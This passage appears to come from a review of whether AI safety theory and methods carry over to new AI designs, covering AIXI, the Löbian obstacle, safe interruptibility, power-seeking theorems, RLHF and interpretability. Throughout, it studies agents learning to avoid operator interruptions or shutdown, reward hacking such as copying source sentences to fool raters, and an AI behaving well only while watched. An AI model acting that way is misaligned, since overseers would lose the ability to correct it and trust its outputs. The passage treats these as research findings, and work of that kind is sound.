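Some of these lessons transfer better than others. The problem with the reward channel should affect any learner that values a signal and can influence its source. The anvil problem depends on a peculiarity of AIXI, its position outside the world it models. A language model trained on many descriptions of computers and how they can be destroyed needn't have this problem.

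The fault behind the anvil problem led to further mathematics. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI considers only environments of a certain computable kind, and AIXI itself isn't computable in that sense. Its hypotheses therefore never include a world that contains a second AIXI, however much evidence it sees. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) credits Meulemans and colleagues with a 2025 extension that lets an agent reason about environments containing other agents like itself. This repair came about 25 years after AIXI was defined, though researchers had recognised the problem long before.

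Researchers have also used AIXI as a standard of comparison. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* calls it a yardstick for any future approach to general AI, even though it is infeasible, and *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) reports that AIXI inspired a formal measure of intelligence. The program MC-AIXI-CTW, which *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes as an efficient approximation of AIXI, replaces AIXI's list of all programs with a much smaller family of predictors and its exhaustive search with random sampling.

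*From AGI to ASI* connects AIXI to language models. Engineers train a language model to reduce its log-loss, a penalty that is small when the model gave the actual next word a high probability. A model with low log-loss can also compress text well, because it can store the words it expects in very few bits. On this view, training a huge predictor on internet text is a limited version of AIXI's prediction over all programs, and it gets closer to AIXI's version as the model grows. To follow AIXI's recipe, engineers would then add explicit planning.

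This is a better fit than critics of formal work in 2013 would probably have expected. But the comparison came after the language models, and engineers didn't need AIXI to build them. What is true of AIXI also may not be true of a model that resembles it.

### Three ways a result can carry over

A theorem holds for another design if its proof uses only properties that the other design also has. For example, the result about quality scores in the earlier discussion of accumulated risk applies to an economy as well as to a theorem-prover. We can test whether a theorem carries over by checking each of its premises against the real system. If a premise is false, the theorem no longer guarantees its conclusion, although the conclusion may still be true.

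An obstacle can also reappear in a new formalism where the original theorem no longer applies. Researchers can check for this by restating the problem under different assumptions. If the obstacle disappears when they drop an assumption that hardly matters, it was specific to the first formalism and probably has little relevance to AI.

A model may instead be an ideal that real systems approximate, as physicists' frictionless surfaces are. To apply a theorem about the ideal to a real system, someone must measure how far the system is from the ideal and show that the conclusion changes only gradually with that distance. Yudkowsky's infinite chess player shows why this matters. It can search every game to the end, so it never needs to estimate who is ahead mid-game, whereas every practical chess program does. A program on a bigger computer plays more like the ideal but still needs those estimates.

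### The Löbian obstacle in other formalisms

The Löbian obstacle arises because an agent that acts only on proof can't accept, as a general rule, that whatever its own formal system proves is true. It is a good case for testing whether a problem reappears when the assumptions change, because researchers have changed most of the original ones since 2013.

One objection was that the original theorem doesn't limit the length of a proof, while a real machine has to stop searching at some point. For a single statement and a fixed limit, a system can verify that short proofs are trustworthy by going through all of them, but then using a faster successor would save little, if any, time.

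In 2016, Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources. Suppose a system can prove that, for every sufficiently large number k, the statement p(k) is true if it has a proof within a certain length. If that length limit grows fast enough compared with the logarithm of k, the system can prove p(k) itself for every sufficiently large k. So a general rule of self-trust causes the same problem as before, even when proof length is limited. Critch had to adapt the original argument to track how much each step lengthens the proof.

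The bounded theorem that blocks an agent from trusting its successor also lets two other agents trust each other in the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting whatever the other does. Suppose each player is a program that can read the other's code and cooperates if it finds a proof, within k symbols, that the other will cooperate. The programs' formal system can prove that a short proof of mutual cooperation would lead both to cooperate. By Critch's theorem, such a proof then exists if k is large enough, and both programs find it, even though each one's choice depends on the other's.

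### Replacing proof with probability

Agents that reason with probabilities avoid the original obstacle but still face a milder difficulty, which a single sentence can produce. Let G be the sentence "the agent's probability for G is less than 0.5", and suppose the agent always knows its own probabilities exactly.

1. If its probability for G is below 0.5, the agent is certain of this, so it is certain that G is true. Its probability for G should then be 1.
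2. If its probability for G is 0.5 or more, it is certain that G is false. Its probability for G should then be 0.

Either way there is a contradiction. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász removed it by giving the agent slightly imperfect knowledge of itself. If the agent's probability for a sentence lies strictly between two numbers, the agent is certain that it does, but needn't know the exact value. The agent can then give G a probability of exactly 0.5. It is certain that this probability is extremely close to 0.5, but doesn't know whether it is slightly below.

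Christiano and his co-authors proved that a single assignment of probabilities can satisfy this rule for all sentences at once, but their proof gives no way to calculate it. Demski and colleagues note that the system isn't computationally feasible, so a result that relied on it would remain somewhat unrealistic.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues, 2016) supplied an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet had time to settle. It might give a probability of 10% to a distant digit of π being 7, then change that to 0 or 1 when it finishes the calculation. Philosophers usually call beliefs irrational if a bookmaker could offer a set of bets that is certain to take the believer's money. Demski and colleagues explain that this standard is unfair to a reasoner with limited computing power, since the bookmaker may have done more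 of the calculation. Logical induction requires only that no bookmaker with a reasonably simple and fast strategy can exploit the beliefs.

A logical inductor has a kind of trust in its later self. Roughly, if it supposes that its future probability for a statement will be above 90%, it now gives that statement a probability of at least about 90%. Taken literally, this rule fails for the sentence "my future probability for this sentence will not be above 90%", because the sentence is false if that probability is above 90%. The theorem avoids this problem by replacing the sharp cutoff at 90% with a gradual one.

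This resembles parametric polymorphism in the 2013 draft, which let an agent infer only a slightly weaker version of what its successor had proved. In all three systems, exact self-trust leads to a contradiction, but slightly weaker self-trust doesn't. This pattern seems to have carried over from the original discovery, but the proofs didn't, and each group had to find a new one.

Logical induction's guarantees are also about the long run. Demski and colleagues write that a logical inductor's early beliefs "can be almost anything", because it hasn't yet had time to make them coherent. A guarantee that an agent's beliefs will eventually be sensible is little help if the agent has to decide today whether to build a successor.

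### From trusting beliefs to trusting decisions

Tiling requires a rule for choosing actions as well as reliable beliefs. Demski and colleagues use updateless decision theory, under which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it made its latest observations. They want to show that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

The problem is easy in one version of the theory, where the agent picks a complete policy in advance, covering everything it might observe. As long as rewards depend only on what the agent does and not on how it is built, any policy that involves self-modification has an equally good counterpart that doesn't. But Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because the agent makes every decision at the start and so never has to trust a later one.

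In the other version, the agent chooses each action when the time comes, so it has to judge later choices that it can't yet predict, knowing only the rule that will produce them. Demski and colleagues prove that this agent has no reason to modify itself, but only under strong assumptions. Each self-modification may change only one future choice, and the agent must expect its separate choices to fit together. The agent must also be able to estimate how good its best later choice will be before it knows what that choice is. They seem least comfortable with this last assumption, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and they call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

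They describe their results as sketches, and say that tiling theorems have "a long way to go" before they can offer significant practical advice. They also hope that the same mathematics might help to say when a person can trust an AI, or when an AI would be content to let people switch it off. The 2013 draft didn't emphasise these uses, which would make tiling relevant to AIs that never build a successor.

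The logical version of the problem also remains. Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, suggests that an agent can get basic tiling by proving that a proof of safety will exist, instead of proving safety directly. If a successor acts only on proof, its own rule guarantees that a proof will exist for any action it takes. Payor notes that somebody proposed this idea 13 years earlier. But the agent still can't conclude that an action with such a proof is safe.

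So the obstacle does reappear in other models, usually in a milder form, but the range is limited to idealised reasoners that can make statements about their own reliability. The papers are also less independent than they appear, because most of the researchers had worked with MIRI and were looking for this problem. None of the papers showed that a practical AI would encounter it.

### Theorems about broad classes of agents

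Other researchers have tried to prove results that apply to many designs from the start. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong asked whether an AI that learns by trial and error would learn to resist people who sometimes override its actions. They called an agent safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best without them.

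The answer differs between Q-learning and Sarsa, two very similar textbook methods. Both keep a table of how valuable each action is in each situation, and update an entry by adding the reward just received to the value of the next action. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, whether or not the agent takes it, while Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent takes.

Suppose that opening a valve earns no immediate reward but leads to a situation where the best next action is worth 10. Half the time, an operator steps in and forces an action worth 2 instead. Q-learning still values opening the valve at 10, while Sarsa values it at about 6, the average of 10 and 2. If the agent has another option worth 8, where the operator never intervenes, Sarsa learns to choose that option and so avoid the operator, while Q-learning still learns to open the valve.

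Orseau and Armstrong showed that Q-learning is safely interruptible without modification, and that a small change to the update rule makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. They also proved that an idealised, uncomputable agent like AIXI can be made safely interruptible in deterministic computable environments. Their definition therefore applies to very different designs, but whether a design satisfies it can depend on a single term in an equation. A result proved for one design may therefore not hold for a closely related one.

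*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Alex Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, is about a much broader class of procedures, those whose choices people can redirect by changing settings such as the goal. Suppose an agent can switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it reach any of three others. Of all the ways to rank the four outcomes without ties, three-quarters put one of those three first, so an agent that picks the best outcome will usually stay on.

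An earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues covered only optimal behaviour. Turner and Tadepalli then showed that similar counting works for several very different ways of making decisions, including some that settle for a good-enough outcome. They removed an unrealistic premise and kept much of the conclusion.

But "most settings" is only a count, so to conclude that a real AI will probably avoid being switched off, you also have to assume that its developers are about as likely to end up with one setting as another. This is the principle of indifference again, with the same weakness it had when Sinick applied it to ten billion designs. Developers try to train AIs that allow people to switch them off, and the theorem can't show how often they will fail.

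### Do capable agents need a model of the world?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved perhaps the most ambitious of these results in *General agents contain world models*. They claim that any agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of how its environment works, however its builders designed or trained it. This world model is a set of probabilities for what will happen next after each action in each state.

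The proof works by asking the agent to pick between goals. Suppose you want to know the probability p that opening a valve halfway lowers the water level within an hour. Give the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- Press a red button, then open the valve halfway on 100 occasions and see the level fall at most k times.
- Press a green button, then do the same and see it fall more than k times.

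When k is 0, a competent agent will nearly always press green, and when k is 100 it has to press red. If you raise k one step at a time and the agent switches at about 30, p is about 0.3. You can therefore learn about the reservoir just by watching which button the agent presses, and repeating this for every state and action gives a complete world model.

The error in this estimate has a precise limit. Let n be the greatest number of steps in the goals that the agent can handle, and let δ be its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. (With δ = 0.1, it succeeds at least 90% as often as the best agent would.) The error in the estimate of p is then at most

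√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.24 for goals of 11 steps, 0.07 for 101 steps and 0.02 for 1,001 steps. The limit changes gradually, as the test for an ideal requires. The formula gives the minimum that an imperfect agent must know.

The theorem gives much less assurance about rare events. If an event's probability p is one in a thousand, the limit on the error in the agent's estimate is about 0.0015 even for goals of 1,001 steps, which is larger than p. The agent could therefore treat the event as impossible and stay within the limit. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent needn't learn transitions with a low probability. This is unfortunate for safety because many of the events that people most want an AI to understand are rare disasters.

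Agents that optimise only the immediate result of their next action are an exception to the theorem. Richens and colleagues proved that the behaviour of even a perfect agent of this type needn't reveal anything about how its environment works. For the agents it does cover, the theorem shows that this information is present in their behaviour, but not that they use it to plan.

The theorem's premises are fairly restrictive. The environment has a finite number of states, its rules never change, and the agent sees everything relevant. Every state must be reachable from every other, which rules out irreversible changes such as permanently flooding a valley. The agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances, and its failure rate stays below the limit for every goal the proof uses.

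*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of these premises by allowing the agent to act at random and to see only part of its environment. But the theorem then holds only if δ is below a half. Otherwise the agent could choose between the two buttons by tossing a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing.

Cifuentes admits that the result for partial vision is somewhat counterintuitive, since it covers an agent that can't tell any two states apart. It can cover such an agent because the goals refer to what really happens, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing it. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent wouldn't need to understand the world. He adds that the result might also fail if slow success counted for less than fast success. The theorem still holds here without the premise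 of full vision, but it implies something different about the agent.

### Do current systems meet the premises?

The table applies these theorems to a language-model agent, a language model that carries out tasks through actions such as running programs or searching the web.

| Result | Most demanding premise | Does a language-model agent meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and Armstrong | A learner of a specified kind that keeps trying every action in every situation | No. Developers mostly train these models on the actions they actually take, which is closer to Sarsa than to Q-learning |
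| Turner and Tadepalli | Changing the settings redirects behaviour, in enough different ways | Partly. Instructions redirect it, but developers don't train it for all goals alike |
| Richens and colleagues | A limited failure rate on every goal that the proof uses, in a fully visible world | No. It sees only part of the world and can fail completely at particular tasks |
| Cifuentes | A failure rate below a half on goals about the true state of the world | Not reliably, though it may act at random and see only part of the world |

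None of these results guarantees anything about a leading system of 2026. Failure on particular tasks matters most for the result from Richens and colleagues, who say that a realistic agent could be excellent at some long goals and hopeless at others. For such an agent, their formula places no useful limit on the error.

They tested whether the conclusion holds even when the premise fails. They randomly generated one environment with 20 states and 5 actions, trained agents on records of random behaviour in it, and extracted a world model from each agent's choices. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied the theorem's premise. The extracted models were still accurate on average, and their average error shrank with longer goals at about the rate the formula predicts. This result is encouraging, but it comes from an experiment in one very small environment, so a supporter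 who relies on it can't claim the certainty of a proof.

Engineers have already used the theorem to justify building world models. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites a 2025 proof of this kind to argue that general-purpose agents need them, and then trains a language model to predict how an agent's digital surroundings will respond. The theorem implies that a sufficiently capable agent already contains a world model. A separate one may still be useful, because today's agents may not be capable enough, and a model hidden in an agent's choices is less convenient than one that engineers can run directly.

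Richens and colleagues hope that extracting world models will also help with safety. Proposals like *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* need an accurate mathematical model of the world, and the theorem suggests that people could extract one from a capable agent. But the verifier would then rely on a model taken from the system it is checking, and that model is least dependable for rare events.

### Are there simple laws of intelligence?

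John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, accepts that much of the current mathematics will become obsolete, but he advises looking for principles simple and general enough to survive. His main example is a theorem Emmy Noether published in 1918, which shows that every symmetry in the laws of physics implies a conserved quantity. For instance, if the laws are the same today as yesterday, energy is conserved. Her proof, which was for classical physics, did not carry over to quantum mechanics, but the principle did, and it helped physicists find the new theory.

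Wentworth applies this to his own research on abstraction. He proved that when information passes through a long enough chain, each piece is either lost completely or preserved almost perfectly. He expects some version of this result to hold even if researchers replace his definitions of "information" and "distance". He doesn't recommend jumping straight to the next framework, because there are too many candidates and he thinks researchers need established principles to narrow them down.

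Sinick's bridge argument also relied on discoveries that narrow the search, but he thought they had to come from experiments, whereas Wentworth thinks theory can supply some of them. Noether's theorem only partly supports Wentworth, because it started from classical laws that physicists had been testing for more than two centuries, and formal work on AI in 2013 had no comparably tested laws to start from.

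Lasting principles are also easier to recognise in hindsight than in advance. Wentworth mostly relies on judgement to spot them early, and suggests that simplicity and generality are the main signs. But he also mentions that before physicists could accept special relativity, they had to abandon the assumption that velocities simply add up. That assumption was simple and seemed completely general, but it was false.

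Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, doubted that intelligence has many laws of this kind. In *Realism about rationality* (2018), he contrasted momentum with the fitness of a living thing. Momentum is mass times velocity, a short formula that applies to both planets and billiard balls. Fitness is also a useful concept, but you need to know a great deal about a particular animal's body and surroundings to work out its fitness. Ngo thought MIRI's research made sense if intelligence was like momentum, but he suspected intelligence was more like fitness.

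Ngo didn't count AIXI as the simple law he doubted, though it may look like one. He reasoned that physics describes every atom in a rabbit but doesn't give biologists a simple account of rabbits. In the same way, we learn little about how a practical mind works from AIXI's brute-force search over all programs.

The theorem about world models is harder to dismiss, because it applies to imperfect agents and has a short proof. But it is compatible with Ngo's position. Biology also has general truths, such as that every animal needs a source of energy, and a vet can learn very little from them about a sick rabbit. The claim that a capable agent must have learned how its environment works may be similar. It limits what an AI can be like inside without showing what the AI will try to do.

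Issa Rice examined the disagreement in a 2020 post, *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux in the "realism about rationality" debate*. (HRAD stands for "highly reliable agent designs", MIRI's name for much of its mathematical research.) Rice found it unclear what the two sides disagreed about, partly because people gave different reasons for doing the research. One reason was to make researchers less confused about matters such as how an agent should reason about its own future choices, so that they can avoid or recognise mistakes. Another was to find a theory of rationality precise enough for people to use in building an AI from the ground up.

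Ngo's doubt is a serious problem for the second purpose. Engineers can stack one layer of a computer on another because each layer behaves almost exactly as its theory predicts, and a theory as loose as that of biological fitness wouldn't be precise enough to build on in this way. The first purpose doesn't require such precision. A critic of it would have to argue that the confusion is harmless, or that studying real systems would clear it up faster.

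The work that followed the Löbian obstacle serves one of these two purposes better than the other. Nobody could build an AI on a logical inductor whose early beliefs may be nearly arbitrary, or on a tiling theorem that assumes each self-modification changes only one choice. But in 2013 Christiano could say only that there was something here that nobody understood, and researchers now know that exact self-trust leads to contradictions in several formalisms and that relaxing it slightly avoids them.

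## Have safety methods carried over when AI designs changed?

Researchers developed several safety methods on AI systems that have since been replaced by very different designs, so we can check whether those methods carried over. If each change of design had made the earlier research useless, Yudkowsky's claim that ideas carry over would look much weaker.

This evidence bears only indirectly on theorems about agents that act on proof, because it mostly concerns methods developed by experiment, and many of the changes affected only the network architecture. Researchers can adjust an experimental method when it stops working, but a theorem guarantees nothing about a design that violates its premises. People also hear more about the methods that survived, so the record probably looks better than it should.

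### Learning from human preferences

The best-documented case is training on people's choices. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train AIs on tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't write a formula for it. Their method repeats three steps:

1. An agent acts in a simulated world. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
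2. A neural network called a reward model learns to score clips in a way that predicts the person's choices.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the agent so that its behaviour scores higher.

If R₁ and R₂ are the total scores of two clips, the reward model's probability that the person will prefer the first is

P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training changes the scores until these probabilities fit the person's choices as well as possible.

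Simulated robots trained on 700 human choices per task did nearly as well on eight standard tasks as robots trained on the true reward. On seven Atari games, 5,500 choices per game gave mixed results. Training on human choices worked better than training on the score in a driving game, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In another game, the agent never got past the first level. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using 900 choices, which people made in less than an hour.

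The method had already worked with two kinds of network. For the robots, the reward model was a small network with two layers of 64 units, and for the games it was a network designed to process images. The researchers also used different reinforcement learning algorithms for the robots and the games.

### From games to text

Some of the same people later applied the method to GPT-2, a transformer trained to predict text from the web. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to pick the best of four story continuations or four summaries. They described this as "straightforwardly applying reward learning to language generation". The formula above hardly changed. Its denominator has four terms instead of two, one for each option.

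They did have to rebuild some parts. A robot's reward model can start from random settings, but one that judges text has to understand language, so they built it out of the language model itself. They also had to stop the model from drifting into nonsense that happened to score well. They did this by subtracting a penalty:

adjusted score = r − β × log(π / ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score for a piece of text, π is the probability that the model in training gives that text, and ρ is the probability that the original model gave it. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If training makes a text a hundred times more probable, the penalty is about 4.6β. Researchers call this a KL penalty because its average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Without the penalty, the model wrote things like "sound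 flowed instantly easily easily easily".

Five thousand choices were plenty to train the model on style. People preferred the trained model's cheerful continuations to the original model's 88% of the time. Summaries went less well, which Ziegler and colleagues blamed on the quality of their data. They collected choices continuously while the model trained, which made careless labelling hard to catch.

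Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, fixed much of this using larger models in the style of GPT-3. They collected choices in large batches and stayed in close contact with the people making them. Those people agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained this way, beat human-written summaries in 61% of comparisons. A model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries did so in 43%.

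| | Robots and games (2017) | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3-style models (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people compared | Two short video clips | Four pieces of text | Two summaries |
| Starting point of the reward model | Random settings | The language model | A model trained on human-written summaries |
| Number of choices | 700 per robot task, 5,500 per game | 5,000 for style, 60,000 for summaries | About 65,000 |
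| When people made them | Throughout training | Before or throughout training | In large batches |
| Penalty for drifting from the original model | No | Yes | Yes |

Training on demonstrations before preferences also carried over from the Atari work. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) points out that an agent learns little from preferences if it explores at random, because all its clips look alike and a person has nothing informative to choose between. The paper therefore trained the agent on expert demonstrations first, then used preferences to improve on them. Stiennon and colleagues used the same order, with human-written summaries as the demonstrations.

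By the earlier test of what counts as a new design, the move from games to text was a fairly large change. The new system represented the world through language and had learned most of what it knew before anybody compared its outputs. But it was still a neural network that engineers could adjust towards a higher score, and the method requires little else. The formula for P, which comes from a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, requires even less. It involves only options and choices, so it applies equally well to backflips and summaries.

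The same reasoning suggests that the method would not work for MIRI's proof-based agent, which needs a goal it can reason about in its formal system and could prove very little about an opaque network's scores. Diffusion language models pose a smaller problem. A standard language model can calculate the probability of a text by multiplying its probabilities for each successive word, but a diffusion model doesn't write in a fixed order, so engineers have to estimate the quantities in the KL penalty some other way.

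### The failures carried over too

The reward model only approximates what people want, and in every version the AI found places where the two differed. In 2017, when Christiano and colleagues collected people's choices only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same rally endlessly.

The 2019 summarisers learned to copy whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles, though they were good at skipping irrelevant openings. On Reddit posts, people preferred these summaries to human-written ones by 96% to 4%, but they slightly preferred the first three sentences of the post to the models' summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that people had been checking mainly for copying because it was a quick way to confirm that a summary was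 accurate. In 2020 the models learned to write longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered their advantage by about five percentage points, so length explained only part of their success.

The KL penalty also made a new failure possible. In one of the 2019 experiments, a programming mistake reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the mistake also affected the penalty, so the text stayed fluent. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

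Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the general problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people to supply the "true" scores. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised language models to score well on the smaller reward models. The true score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller reward model's score kept rising.

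One way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one that scores highest. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The true score then follows

R = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β depend on the reward model (this β has nothing to do with the strength of the penalty). Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The true score peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. It is back to zero at d = 4, so choosing the best of roughly 24 million answers would be no better than taking the first one. Reinforcement learning follows a slightly different curve, d × (α − β × log d), which also rises and falls.

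Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results with 60,000. The true score peaked at almost the same distance for language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. In their experiments, the KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early. It didn't improve the true score a model could reach at a given distance, although they warned that this might depend on their settings.

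They compared their results with a simple mathematical model in which the stand-in equals the true score plus independent random noise. If the true score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, the true score should keep rising, half as fast as the stand-in. It fell instead, so at least one of the model's assumptions was false. This is a small example of what Yudkowsky hoped wrong models would provide. The experiment revealed the fall, and the mathematics showed that noise of this simple kind couldn't explain it.

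Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that adjust a language model directly on people's choices. The formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods too, with GPT-4's verdicts used in place of the true score. A quadratic curve in d fits about equally well, so we shouldn't read much into the exact shape. Correcting for answer length didn't stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

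In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used information theory to derive a limit on performance that accounts for the amount of preference data, and proved that a suitable procedure can reach it. Their scaling law also closely fitted experiments in which a 70-billion-parameter model stood in for the human and the reward models had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

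The failure has therefore carried over to new designs at least as well as the method has. This partly supports MIRI. Yudkowsky's example of an AI that makes people smile also relies on a gap between a measurable target and what people want, and his argument doesn't depend on a particular architecture. But nobody could have used it to work out how far they could safely optimise a summariser, or to predict that copying would fool people. Researchers learned those things by experimenting on the systems, as Sinick and Karnofsky would have expected.

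### Looking inside different networks

Preference learning relies on judgments of a network's outputs. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside the network, so we might expect their methods to depend more on its architecture. They developed several of these methods for transformers. Mamba and RWKV are recurrent language models that, unlike transformers, have no attention layers.

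In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three such methods on recurrent models:

- Steering changes a model's behaviour as it writes. Researchers record its internal activity during two contrasting kinds of answer, calculate the average difference, and add that difference back in.
- The tuned lens trains a small translator for each layer, which turns the layer's activity into a guess at the next word. It shows how a prediction develops on its way through the network.
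- Probing looks for knowledge that a model isn't expressing. The researchers trained models to give false answers under certain conditions and tested whether the correct answers were still detectable inside.

Most of the methods worked on recurrent networks. Researchers could improve some of them by using the summary of earlier input that a recurrent network carries forward, which a transformer doesn't have.

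*Towards Universality* (Wang et al., 2024) compared Mamba with a transformer in more detail. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature might respond to legal language, for example. Most features in one model had a similar one in the other.

The researchers also found that Mamba continues repeated patterns with a circuit much like a transformer's. If "Mrs Dalloway" has appeared in a text and "Mrs" comes up again, the circuit lets the model look back and predict "Dalloway". One small difference is that Mamba stores information about a word when it reaches the next word, while the transformer shows no such delay. Someone who assumed that the circuits matched exactly would look for the information in the wrong place.

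These results are encouraging for interpretability, but they cover only a modest change in design. All these models learned to predict the next word of similar text. An agent like LeCun's would differ from a transformer much more than Mamba does.

### Do networks converge?

Huh and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argue that as networks become more capable, their representations of the world become more similar, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. One reason is that few representations work well for many tasks, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Larger networks are also more likely to find a good representation, and training tends to favour simple ones. The name refers to Plato's idea that what we see is a shadow of a deeper reality. On this view, all the networks are learning to model that reality.

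They measured similarity by comparing neighbours. For example, with 1,000 captioned pictures, they would find the ten pictures that a vision network represents most similarly to a picture of a dog on a beach, and the ten captions that a language model represents most similarly to the dog picture's caption. If three of those captions belong to the ten pictures, the dog picture scores 0.3. The average score over all the pictures measures how alike the two networks are.

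Matching by chance would give a score of about 0.01. The best pairs of language and vision models scored about 0.16, and scores were higher for more capable language models. But 0.16 is far below the maximum of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap was mostly noise or reflected important differences between the representations.

With only 1,000 pictures, a dog's nearest neighbours may simply be the other dogs, so two networks can also score as similar on this measure without making the same finer distinctions. Millions of pictures would be a harder test. Some other similarity measures tend to rise automatically as networks get wider, which can be mistaken for convergence.

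Even if two AIs represented people, money and deception in exactly the same way, one could deceive people for money while the other didn't. Convergence in how AIs represent the world would therefore help researchers reuse their tools for finding out what an AI knows, but it would help much less with finding out what the AI is trying to do.

### If the first dangerous AI isn't a language model

Some people who study the safety of language models expect that the first AI capable of taking over the world won't be a language model. It might learn mainly by updating a store of memories, combine a neural network with a logical system, or learn to pursue goals before it learns much about the world. They can still defend their research if they assume that the new AI will be at least as capable as today's but not wildly superhuman, and that developers will be able to train it to do specific things.

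Some research would transfer directly. A test that presents an AI with a situation and records what it does works on any AI that can take part. Researchers could also repeat an experiment even if its results don't carry over, because the useful part is knowing which question to ask. For example, they have trained language models to pursue a hidden objective and then challenged other teams to discover it, and they could do the same with a new kind of AI.

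Other research would help indirectly. If language models do much of the work of building their successors, a trustworthy one could monitor the new AI and would be less likely to sabotage its training. But better-behaved language models might also speed up the development of a more dangerous AI.

Many safety methods assume less about an AI's design than their inventors could have assumed. Much of the research on language models requires only that the system learns, and some methods for controlling an AI require only that it is a program running on a computer. Designs may also change gradually. Engineers can add new kinds of layers to a transformer and phase out the old ones, and there may never be a clear point when it stops being a language model.

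Some methods could still fail to carry over. Tools that display which earlier words a transformer attends to need rebuilding for a network without attention, and reading a model's written reasoning works only if it reasons in text. Recurrent networks may be easier to interpret in other ways, but that wouldn't replace the written reasoning.

A test could also run on a new AI but no longer measure the same thing. Suppose a questionnaire reliably identifies language models that flatter their users. A different kind of AI might pass it and still flatter people, because its answers aren't connected to its behaviour in the way a language model's are. Researchers could discover this only by comparing the test results with the new AI's behaviour, which they couldn't do until they had the AI to work with.

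An AI that keeps learning after its release would raise a similar problem. Much of the behaviour of today's language models comes from their initial training on human writing, and safety researchers partly rely on that. The longer an AI learns from other experience, the less its initial training may affect its behaviour.

This defence probably depends most on its assumption about capability. That assumption excludes an AI clever enough to recognise every test and behave well only while people are watching, the sort of AI MIRI worried about most. Even if all the research transfers, somebody could do more good by working on something else, as Sinick argued about MIRI.

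### Will the research survive until superintelligence?

The changes discussed so far are mostly ones engineers made to an AI's design. An AI can also change by becoming more capable, and a safety method that still works after a redesign may fail after a gain in capability. Replacing the algorithm that adjusts a network's connections probably has little effect on how kind a language model is, because that depends more on the training data. A sudden gain in abilities could matter much more, as in Yudkowsky's example of the smile-seeking AI.

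Research on preference learning provides a little evidence about this. Gao and colleagues compared two language models, one about five times the size of the other, and found that they over-optimised by similar amounts. But neither model could do anything worse than write a bad answer, so the comparison can't show what would happen with an AI that understood its reward model and could tamper with it.

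Some safety researchers are certain that the basic approach to AI will change before anyone builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. They argue that most fields have a few hard central problems, and that small advances made before anyone solves them rarely stay useful afterward. By this reasoning, if nobody has yet solved the central problem of AI safety, most current work on language models will be obsolete by the time it matters most.

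Others answer that many fields advance mainly through small improvements that combine easily. Computer chess and much of medicine developed this way, and so do language models, since engineers can work separately on the data, the layers and the hardware. The first group replies that engineers can work separately only because deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, has already solved its central problem. That may be right, but many experts didn't notice when that problem was solved. So safety researchers may not be able to tell whether their own central problem remains unsolved.

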